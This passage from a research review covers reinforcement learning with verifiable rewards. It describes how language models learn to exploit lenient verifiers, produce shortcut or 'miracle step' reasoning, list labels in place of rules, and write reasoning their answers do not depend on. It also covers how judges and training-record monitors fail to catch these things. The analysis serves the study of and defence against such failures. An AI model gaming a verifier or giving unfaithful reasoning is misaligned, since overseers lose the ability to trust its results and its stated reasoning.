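The last row of Egashira and colleagues' table differs from the others because the verifier's errors are systematic. The verifier accepts any answer close enough to the right one, and the model can learn to give such answers. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer passed. Nearly all groups then gave no learning signal, and accuracy stopped improving. When errors are random, the model can't learn to exploit them, because a wrong answer that passes once would usually fail the next time.

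The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because the rewards pushed them towards overestimating or underestimating. When the verifier accepted any answer containing a particular word, accuracy fell to almost zero for one of the words they tried.

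Systematically rejecting correct answers did less harm, because the models learned to avoid the kinds of answers the verifier rejected. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though with a long delay. A model can't adapt this way if the verifier rejects every answer in a whole subject area.

Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from 58 studies. Random verifier errors mostly slow learning, but training can plateau or collapse when the verifier accepts wrong answers that the model can learn to produce. Systematic errors that the model can't exploit reduce accuracy gradually or do little harm. In one comparison, training reward was 8.4 points higher with the incomplete MBPP tests than with a stricter suite, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.2 points. Of the 46 studies that trained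 a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the pattern may not hold as well for other families. A verifier's error rates can also change as the model improves. In one test outside training, the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger.

### How reward can rise while correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses accepted errors by dividing a model's answers into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, with probabilities c, e and n. The average reward is c + e, so moving probability from correct answers to accepted errors leaves it unchanged.

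Suppose a model has a separate logit for each of three answers to a prompt. It gives the correct answer 30% of the time, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 60% of the time, and an answer that the verifier rejects 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.9, so subtracting it from each reward gives the two accepted answers a weight of +0.1 and the rejected answer a weight of −0.9. The average change in each logit is the answer's weight times its probability.

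| | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Weight | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Average change in logit | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.09 |
| Change in probability, in points per unit of training | −0.18 | +1.44 | −1.26 |
| Probability when the reward reaches 0.99 | 20% | 79% | 1% |

The error that the verifier accepts appears twice as often as the correct answer, so training reinforces it twice as much in total. The reward rises from 0.90 to 0.99 while the share of correct answers falls from 30% to 20%.

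Acceptance rises by 1.26 points per unit of training, which would raise correctness by 0.42 points if correct answers kept their one-third share of accepted answers. But their share shrinks, which lowers correctness by 0.60 points, so correctness falls overall. Moya and colleagues prove that training produces a period of rising reward and falling correctness exactly when, at some moment, the loss from the shrinking share exceeds the gain from rising acceptance.

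They also derive a condition for the accepted errors' share to grow. Let s = e/(c + e) be that share, and let g_c, g_e and g_n be the gradients of log c, log e and log n. The share grows exactly when

(g_e − g_c) · (g_c − g_n) + s · |g_e − g_c|² > 0

The first term measures whether changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. It can be positive or negative. The second term is never negative and reflects that accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share. In the example, the terms are −1 and 2s, so the share s grows whenever it is above one half. With s = 2/3, the sum is +1/3.

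When a model's answers share parameters, training can lower correctness even if fewer than half of the accepted answers are initially wrong. Moya and colleagues simulated such a model and found that correctness rose when 10% of accepted answers were initially wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when 50% were.

They then tested a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on the task of replacing the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had the right last two digits but was otherwise wrong, so copying the hint produced an accepted error. Before running GRPO, they fine-tuned the model to give about 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The hints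 and the fine-tuning made the accepted errors unusually easy to find, so this result shows how severe the problem can get rather than how common it is.

### Wrong answers shared between prompts

The one-prompt example also leaves out the effect of other prompts. If a model tends to give the same wrong answer to many prompts, rejecting it on one prompt makes it less likely on the others too. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a tiny model trained on the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, but each problem always had exactly one.

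Suppose a fraction u of the problems accept a certain wrong answer, the model gives it equally often on all of them, and every problem has a pass rate of V. Under mean-centring, the answer gets a weight of 1 − V where it passes and −V where it fails. The average is

u · (1 − V) − (1 − u) · V = u − V

In this simplified case, a wrong answer that passes on 60% of the problems becomes more likely when the pass rate is 50%, but less likely once the pass rate exceeds 60%.

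Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when each chosen answer passed on only one problem, and true accuracy was 97%. When the same chosen answer passed on all 64 problems, 16% were wrong and true accuracy was 84%. The increase to 16% is within the variation between runs, and the share of wrong answers fell slightly in the median run. With a learning rate three times higher, however, it rose sharply in all ten runs. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing the answer stopped mattering, which supports their explanation.

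They suggest this may be why earlier studies disagree about whether training amplifies errors the verifier accepts. For example, the incomplete MBPP tests did little harm, and gaps in such tests may be specific to individual problems. Their model has only about 100,000 parameters, so the idea still needs to be tested at a realistic scale.

### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a trainer can't, in general, detect accepted errors from the rewards, answers and gradients of a run. In the example above, suppose the labels were swapped, so that the answer with a probability of 60% was correct and the one with 30% was the accepted error. The verifier would still accept both answers, and every reward, gradient and update would be identical, but correctness would now rise from 60% to 79%. A monitor that uses only the training record must produce the same result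 in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

The same argument shows that no automatic correction using only this record can always reduce accepted errors without reducing correct answers, because a change that helps under one set of labels does harm under the other. A KL penalty can't guarantee this either, since it limits how far the model moves regardless of which accepted answers are correct. The proof only rules out guarantees that hold for every possible set of labels, so a monitor with some independent knowledge of the task, such as the rules for replacing digits, can still succeed.

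An audit supplies the missing information, the true label of an accepted answer. Moya and colleagues use audits to add a second push to each update, away from the accepted errors the auditor found. They first remove the part of this push that would change how fast total acceptance grows, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. In the example, a correction of strength 0.5 would make correct answers gain 3.68 points per unit of training instead of losing 0.18. Accepted errors would lose 2.42 points, and the reward would rise as fast as before.

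In the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised correctness on new prompts to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. Even a quarter is a lot for people to label, but much less outside information may be enough. Egashira and colleagues found that using an exact verifier on one step in ten turned plateaus into delays, although preventing a collapse took one step in two. Li and colleagues' results suggest starting with wrong answers that the model already gives on many problems. Two repairs to their verifier removed the same number of accepted errors but led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart, and the better repair targeted those answers.

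Moya and colleagues' theory assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and exact average gradients. It also assumes that the verifier, the correct labels and the mix of prompts never change, and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The guarantee for audits also requires the audits to cover every accepted error the model produces and the correction to outweigh the pressure from the reward. Partial audits can work, as the digit task shows, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. If the verifier does reject some correct answers, the correction could reduce accepted errors while total correctness falls, because those rejected answers become rarer too.

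### Updates that help only on the training questions

Higher accuracy on the training questions, even when measured with true labels, doesn't show that a verifier provides a good training signal. Jianzhe Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, trained models that answer questions about images. Each model wrote four answers to a question, one of Google's Gemini models scored them without seeing the reference answer, and the best- and worst-scoring answers formed a pair for DPO. On MathVista, which covers mathematics, this raised one model's accuracy by 9.6 points on the training questions and by 8.0 points on new ones. On MMMU, which covers university subjects, average accuracy across six pairings of a model and a verifier rose by 3.5 points on the training questions but fell by 1.4 points on new ones.

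A wrong ranking is particularly harmful in DPO because when the verifier ranks a wrong answer above a right one, the first update is exactly the opposite of the correct one. If this happens at random with probability ρ, the average update shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ, which is J when both error rates equal ρ. Real errors can also turn the update in an unrelated direction, and Lin measures this with two cosines. Gradient fidelity, F, is the cosine between the verifier's update and the update that correct rankings of the training answers would give. Gradient transferability, T, is the cosine between that correct update and the one that would help on new questions. If the angles for F and T add up to less than 90 degrees, a small enough step along the verifier's update must help on new questions.

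For the MathVista model, F was 0.76 and T was 0.78. The corresponding angles are about 41 and 39 degrees, which add up to less than 90, so the condition holds. For one of the MMMU models, F was 0.38 and T was 0.31, and the angles add up to 140 degrees. The update for that model had a cosine of −0.13 with the helpful direction, although a sum above 90 degrees doesn't by itself prove that an update is harmful.

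Lin's remedy, asymmetric acceptance gating, keeps a pair of answers only if the verifier gives the preferred answer a high score, at least 0.9 in the main experiments. A more common filter keeps pairs with a large gap between the two scores. It would keep a pair scored 0.6 and 0.0, even though 0.6 indicates uncertainty about the answer that training would reinforce. In one model's MMMU answers, 52% of the preferred answers were correct before filtering. Keeping the 40% of pairs with the highest preferred scores raised that share to 87%, while keeping the same number of pairs with the largest gaps lowered it to 47%.

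With the new rule, accuracy on new MMMU questions averaged 1.0 point higher than for the untrained models, and all six pairings did better than without the rule. These differences are small for a test of 200 questions, where one point is about two questions, and the larger models were each trained only once. Lin also trained the models on correct rankings of all the pairs, which raised accuracy by 6.7 points on the training questions but only 0.8 points on new ones. Most of the shortfall on new questions therefore came from weak transfer, which a better verifier would not have fixed.

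## Correct answers reached by shortcut reasoning

A verifier that never misjudges an answer can still reward bad reasoning, as when B's errors cancel out in the multiplication example. Such cases are common on hard problems. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) cites a count for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, in which 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained invalid reasoning.

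### Valid, used and recoverable

Written reasoning can be good in three separate ways. It is valid if each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. It is used if removing or changing it would change the model's answer. The answer is recoverable if a reader can work it out from the reasoning alone.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a solution that is hard to classify. It calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, but a few lines later it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter. If those sides are 5 and 12, a reader can get the answer, 30, from the last line alone, but the written calculation is invalid. The text doesn't show whether the model used its reasoning. The answer clearly didn't come from the 16, but the model may have worked out 13 without writing it down, or recalled it from a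 familiar triangle.

| Reasoning | Valid | Used | Answer recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's two cancelling errors | No | Probably | Yes |
| The hypotenuse solution | No | Not the line with 16 | Yes |
| A sound derivation written after the model has settled on its answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vague notes on which the answer still depends | Unclear | Yes | No |

A model that doesn't use its written reasoning isn't always taking a shortcut, because some tasks need no written working. But that reasoning misleads anyone who reads it to find out how the model reached its answer.

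### Why correct answers might favour correct reasoning

The best argument that none of this matters much comes from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Let v be the share of a model's attempts at a problem that use valid reasoning. Let α be the probability that a valid attempt reaches the right answer, and β the same probability for an invalid one. The average reward is then

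μ = v · α + (1 − v) · β

GRPO subtracts this average and divides by the standard deviation σ, so the two kinds of attempt get average weights of

valid: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − v) · (α − β)/σ

invalid: (β − μ)/σ = −v · (α − β)/σ

If valid reasoning reaches the correct answer with a higher probability (α) than invalid reasoning does (β), valid reasoning gets a positive weight on average and invalid reasoning gets a negative one, even though the verifier checks only the answer. For example, if the share of responses with valid reasoning (v) is 0.3, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the average weights are +1.00 and −0.43. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily raises v.

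The proof assumes that valid reasoning succeeds more often than invalid reasoning, which they attribute to the logical habits a model acquires in pretraining. It also assumes that the group is large enough for stable averages and contains both passes and failures. The first assumption is plausible for problems with open-ended answers, since a faulty derivation seldom produces the right number. It also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that flawed reasoning was rarer among correct answers after ordinary GRPO.

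However, α > β compares averages over all valid and all invalid attempts. Suppose a tenth of the invalid attempts use a shortcut that passes 95% of the time, while the others pass 12% of the time. β is still 0.2, but the shortcut's weight is (0.95 − 0.41)/0.49, or +1.10, which is higher than the weight for valid reasoning. Training therefore reinforces a reliable shortcut even when α > β.

The last step of the proof also has a gap, because a positive average weight doesn't guarantee that v rises. The three-answer example in the discussion of verifier errors is a counterexample if we treat its accepted error as invalid reasoning that reaches the right answer. Valid reasoning then always passes and invalid reasoning passes six times in seven, so α is greater than β, but training still makes valid reasoning rarer.

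By the same algebra, training reinforces any feature that accompanies passing the verifier, not just valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short" to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training. They acknowledge that a model's biases can produce right answers by coincidence, and that training may then reinforce those biases.

### Evidence from judged reasoning

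To test their account, Wen and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had a correct answer and reasoning that a judge model approved. The judge, an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, assessed each solution several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained with DAPO. When only the answers were checked, the original model caught up as the number of attempts grew. When the judge also had to approve the reasoning, the DAPO-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was much less clear on two easier mathematics sets, and it had none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

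They also repeated the DAPO training and found that the share of correct answers with approved reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, when accuracy on most of the easier training questions was close to 100%, a substantial share of the correct answers still had flawed reasoning. Their formula explains this, because once every attempt passes, α and β both equal 1, and the groups provide no learning signal to penalise the remaining invalid reasoning.

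All these results rely on the judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested it by damaging 720 correct solutions in controlled ways. They gave the same solutions to two larger judges, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6. The table shows how often each judge approved them.

| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Wen and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
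| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer inserted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of the reasoning did not affect any judge's approval. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered approval by only three to eight percentage points. The larger judges mainly checked whether the reasoning agreed with a correct final answer, and the original judge also approved most wrong answers.

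A lenient reader might dismiss a single altered number as a slip, so the test doesn't prove that these judges miss every kind of bad argument. Qwen3.6 approved 61.6% of the correct answers from older Qwen2.5 models and 94.8% of those from newer models, so it does respond to something in the text, possibly coherence. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made the steps of school mathematics solutions more coherent, especially on problems the model had newly learned to solve, but warns against treating coherence as validity. Wen and colleagues' evidence is therefore stronger for an improvement in how solutions read than for an improvement in their logic.

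Valid attempts also have to occur before training can reinforce them. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30.2% of these problems stayed below 10% throughout training even though the model sometimes solved them, while 25.6% improved. The rest were either never solved or fell into different groups in repeated runs.

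One of the unlearned problems asks for the volume of the region where |x+y+z| + |x+y−z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are nonnegative. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, so its volume is 32. The model also answered 32, but it described a square with some negative coordinates, gave its area as 16² = 256 and multiplied by an unexplained 1/8, so reinforcing this solution teaches it nothing useful about volumes.

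Chen and colleagues ensured that each group of eight answers included exactly one correct one, reusing earlier correct answers where necessary, but the unlearned problems still didn't improve. Correct answers to these problems had gradients unlike those for other problems, so learning the others hardly helped. GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning on the unlearned problems, and its scores were low at the start of training and stayed low for many of them. If v is close to zero on these problems, there is almost no valid reasoning to reinforce in the way Wen and colleagues' theorem describes. A lucky answer can still give a group both correct and incorrect answers, and so produce a gradient, but that gradient comes only from invalid reasoning.

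### When the answer doesn't need the reasoning

If a model doesn't use its written reasoning, the quality of that reasoning has no effect on the answer. In that case α equals β, and the verdict doesn't favor valid steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) measures how often this happens.

Their causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures use. They cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability pₖ of the answer it originally gave. With the full reasoning of T tokens, that probability is p_T. The score is

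CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed from k = 1 to T

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for equal probabilities and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 from the first token onward, CIR is zero. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last line and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

Their sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the answer can be recovered from the reasoning alone. They delete the answer from the reasoning and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, solve the problem twice, once with the question and the reasoning and once with only the reasoning. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A match doesn't mean the reasoning is valid. B's working would probably score 1 because adding 350 and 58 is easy.

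Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on each of 40 puzzles and algorithmic tasks from the ReasoningGym collection. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, meaning the model had largely settled on its answer before it began to reason. Scores that started high tended to stay high. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

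They then trained the model to answer the same tasks directly, without written reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models that answered directly scored about five points higher on average. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned scored 18 points higher. So the written reasoning didn't improve accuracy on the low-scoring tasks, which the model had learned to solve within its ordinary processing of the prompt. This isn't necessarily a bad way to solve a task such as rotating a matrix, but the written reasoning doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

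Other studies also distinguish between improving a model's reasoning and making the model rely on it more. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) trained models to rate the quality of images and found that their reasoning became more useful while their ratings came to depend on it less. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning easier to monitor, depending on the training data, but not because models rely on their reasoning more.

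Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was brief supervised training on eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, followed by reinforcement learning. The model o3-mini wrote solutions as if teaching a student, and the smaller model learned to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers.

| Solutions imitated first | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
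| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without imitation to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of demonstrations. The model apparently could not find useful reasoning by itself, and a few dozen demonstrations were enough for it to start doing so.

The second remedy needs no demonstrations and adds either CIR or SR to the outcome reward of each attempt. Rewarding one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter score, computed after deleting such paraphrases, and it rose as well. However, neither reward checks whether the steps are true, so reasoning that is clear and influential but invalid can earn both in full. On tasks where the model almost never succeeds,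 the extra rewards didn't reliably raise accuracy.

### Miracle steps

Mathematics competitions test validity better because a correct answer usually requires a long derivation. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators examine correct answers from a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on outcome rewards. They sorted the flawed solutions into six types.

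| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes confused working, then suddenly states the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be right | 18 |
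| Irrelevant error | Gets −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Several of these types fit Wen and colleagues' premise. Cancelling digits gives the wrong result for most fractions, so a model that keeps sampling new answers will usually be penalised for it. Miracle steps, however, can succeed repeatedly. In one example, the model must find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tries two pairs that fail, produces the correct pair without explanation, checks it only for n = 1 and declares it the only solution.

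Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had access to the answers it reached through miracle steps. They made it answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for those with other types of flawed solution. They think memorisation probably contributes, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. An accurate reward reinforces recall because recall produces correct answers. This is a separate problem from memorised answers surfacing when the reward carries no information.

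Stronger models of 2025 made similar errors. On 32 questions where the small model had reached correct answers only through flawed reasoning, reviewers rejected the reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The questions were chosen to provoke such errors, so ordinary rates would be lower.

Their remedy replaces the answer check with a rubric reward. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of things a sound solution must do, such as checking the conditions for a division or linking each result to earlier steps. The rubric must allow any valid method. A four-billion-parameter model, trained to reproduce Gemini's grades, then scores each attempt from 0 to 10. This method was better at spotting flawed solutions than a process reward model or a general prompt listing the six types. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions with a perfect score were flawed.

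Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, separately with an outcome reward and a rubric reward. Their main measure, Verified Pass@1024, is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024, it was 26.7% with the outcome reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward. Across the evaluated solutions, the rubric reward reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because the longer solutions gave the model more opportunities to make them.

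The size of the gain calls for some caution. When only final answers were counted, the AIME 2024 scores were 57.9% and 83.9%, so much of the improvement came from solving more problems by any method. Gemini wrote the rubrics and supplied both the training grades and the final verdicts, although a human check found that it didn't favour the rubric-trained model. Small judging errors also add up over 1,024 attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of flawed solutions, a problem with 300 flawed solutions has a 95% chance of being counted as solved. These errors affect the fall in miracle steps less, because that measure is based on a count of solutions rather than on whether any single attempt succeeds.

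### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

In the cases so far, the shortcut leads to the same answer as valid reasoning. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studies a task where the shortcut is visible in the answer itself. The model gets descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must state a rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with their labels. A model can pass without finding a rule by listing the correct label for each train, writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on.

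Helff and colleagues detect shortcuts by renaming every train and car while leaving colours and other attributes unchanged. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They call an answer a shortcut if it passes on the original trains and fails on the renamed ones. The test wouldn't catch a list that described each eastbound train by its full set of attributes, because renaming doesn't change them.

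The GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models, which had been trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, produced shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none. GPT-5-mini's shortcuts rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. Together, the models produced 40 shortcuts on the benchmark's ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. Some answers presented the list as if it were a rule, stating that a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1, or car 10_1, and so on.

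These model families differ in many ways besides their training rewards, so a controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model with the same recipe, one with the ordinary verifier and one with a verifier that renamed the objects. A gap between the two scores appeared midway through training with the ordinary verifier and kept widening, but it stayed near zero with the renaming verifier.

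The task reverses Wen and colleagues' main premise, since β is higher than α for this shortcut. A complete list always passes, while an honest attempt to find a rule may fail, and fails more often as the tasks get harder. The repair takes unusually little work, because renaming makes the list fail without anyone judging the model's reasoning.

### Defining a shortcut by removing it

Renaming is one kind of counterfactual test, which removes whatever a shortcut would rely on and checks whether the answer still passes. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of shortcut reasoning on such tests and applies it in three settings. In the first, the prompt contains an open hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. In the second, the hint is hidden, for instance as the question's number, and the model learns during training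 that it gives away the answer. In both, the reasoning counts as a shortcut if the model answers correctly with the hint and incorrectly without it.

In the third setting, the verifier has a loophole, such as accepting any number divisible by 5. An answer is a shortcut if it passes this verifier but fails the original one. These shortcuts are accepted errors, discussed earlier, because the answers themselves are wrong.

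The definition doesn't require anyone to interpret the reasoning, but it can misclassify individual answers. If a model copies the hint on a problem it could have solved anyway, its answer counts as faithful. A model that solves a problem only half the time may ignore the hint and answer correctly, then fail by chance when the hint is removed, so its correct answer is wrongly counted as a shortcut.

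When Zhang and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each step and made the model answer, its predictions concentrated on a few options early in shortcut solutions, whereas certainty grew more gradually in faithful ones. This is close to what Yu and colleagues' CIR measures. For Qwen2.5-3B in mathematics, a score based on early certainty ranked a randomly chosen shortcut solution above a randomly chosen faithful one 78% of the time with open hints and 87% with hidden ones. On code, the figures were 64% and 77%. The score might mistake more faithful solutions for shortcuts on an ordinary mixture of problems, because easy problems can also produce early certainty and Zhang and colleagues had selected difficult mathematics questions.

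GPT-4o, which read the text, did worse than the certainty score at identifying shortcuts in every setting. Two leading reward models also accepted many correct answers that depended on a hidden hint, which suggests using their scores as a reward could reinforce such shortcuts.

### Rewarding steps that a program can check

Rubrics and process reward models bring a fallible judge into training. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang et al., 2026) avoids this in chess, where an engine can check many intermediate claims. Its method, verifiable process supervision (VPS), begins by fine-tuning a model on 10,000 synthetic analyses with a fixed layout. Each analysis covers three candidate moves, with what each one captures, how play might continue and the resulting chance of winning. The fixed layout allows a simple program to extract each claim and compare it with the rules or the engine's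 evaluation.

During reinforcement learning, the reward is

R = R_format + R_move + λ · Σ wₖ · rₖ

where rₖ is the score for one type of claim, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the importance of the reasoning as a whole. The weights wₖ add up to one and shift during training towards the claims on which the model does worst. If its captures average 0.9 and its win rates 0.4, the win rates get more weight. This keeps easy claims from dominating after the model has mastered them.

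Kim and colleagues compared VPS with GRPO that rewarded only the format and the move, starting both from the same fine-tuned models. The win-rate error in the table is the average distance between the model's stated chance of winning and the engine's estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency is how often the model chose the move its own analysis rated highest.

| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
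|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, move reward only | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, VPS | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuned | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move reward only | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, VPS | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

When only the move was rewarded, accuracy more than doubled but the analysis got worse. After this training, the Llama model contradicted its own analysis in more than two-thirds of positions. This is direct evidence against a general version of Wen and colleagues' conclusion, and it doesn't rely on a language model to judge the reasoning. VPS kept the accuracy and fixed the analysis, but it hardly improved the choice of moves.

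A smaller experiment on school mathematics gave similar results. With Qwen3-0.6B, answer-only training and VPS both reached about 76% accuracy. After answer-only training, 65.8% of arithmetic steps were correct and the final answer matched the reasoning in 62.1% of solutions, compared with 90.5% and 88.9% after VPS. Kim and colleagues state in their abstract that answer-only training degraded the arithmetic, but in their figures the share of correct steps rose slightly, from 63.8% after fine-tuning to 65.8%, and only the match between reasoning and answer got worse.

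VPS makes the model's stated claims more accurate and more consistent with the move it chooses, but doesn't establish that the model uses those claims to choose. A model could settle on a move immediately, then write an accurate analysis that gives this move the highest win rate, and receive the full reward. Cutting the analysis short and asking for the move, as Yu and colleagues did with their puzzles, would show whether the model had already chosen by that point.

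## Spurious correlations between surface features and reward

A verifier's verdict can also reinforce features of an answer that play no role in solving the task. If answers that open with a certain phrase pass more often than others, training can make the phrase more common, even if it never helped the model get the right answer. The link between the phrase and the reward is then a spurious correlation. The same can happen with an answer's layout or the position of the chosen option in a list. Shortcut reasoning is different because it is a way of reaching an accepted answer, such as listing a label for every train. An opening phrase doesn't produce an answer by itself, although it can change what the model writes next.

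### How strongly training pushes a feature

Let f be the share of answers to a prompt that have the feature. Let a₁ be the acceptance rate of answers with it and a₀ the rate of answers without it. The average reward is

V = f · a₁ + (1 − f) · a₀

Suppose a single logit z controls whether an answer has the feature, and changing z leaves a₁ and a₀ as they are. A small increase in z raises f by f(1 − f) times as much, so the gradient of the average reward is

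dV/dz = f(1 − f) · (a₁ − a₀)

This is also the covariance between having the feature and earning the reward. The table shows the calculation for a case where 60% of answers with the feature pass, compared with 40% of answers without it.

| Frequency f | f(1 − f) | Gradient on the logit | Rate of change in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0.0016 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.0125 |

The push on the logit is nearly three times as strong at f = 0.5. A given change in the logit also moves f further there, so the feature spreads almost eight times as fast. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which roughly doubles all these rates.

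The formula depends on how often answers pass and ignores why. Very different causes can therefore produce the same gradient:

| Why answers with the phrase pass more often | Correct with it | Correct without it | Accuracy once every answer has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase leads the model to write out its working | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| The verifier accepts a third of the wrong answers that contain it | 40% | 40% | 40% |
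| The model chooses between two styles, and the better one includes it | 60% | 40% | 60%, even if someone deletes the phrase |

One important exception is when the model settles on a method first and then decides separately whether to add the phrase. Answers that use the same method then pass equally often with or without the phrase, so a₁ equals a₀ at that decision and the average update does not change the phrase's probability. A phrase that merely accompanies good answers spreads only if something links it to them, such as a shared choice or shared parameters, or if answers containing it happen to pass more often in a small sample.

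### Rewarding a feature on purpose

Egashira and colleagues deliberately used a flawed checker for decimal sums, which accepted every correct answer and also any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was a polite opening word, Qwen3-1.7B ended training at 64.3% accuracy and OLMo3-7B at 54.3%, compared with 85.6% and 93.5% under an exact checker. When the word came from computer programming, they ended at 0.6% and 2.0%.

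In both cases the models learned a style of answer along with the word. After the polite word they mostly wrote sound working. After the programming word they wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output.

Both words guaranteed acceptance, so a₁ was 1 for each and the formula predicts that both would spread. To explain why one did so much more harm, Egashira and colleagues measured each feature's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers with the feature would get from a perfect verifier. If answers with the feature are correct at a rate of c₁ and the others at a rate of c₀, the algebra used earlier for valid reasoning gives, under mean-centring,

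C = (1 − f) · (c₁ − c₀)

Egashira and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of answers before training. Their C also includes GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

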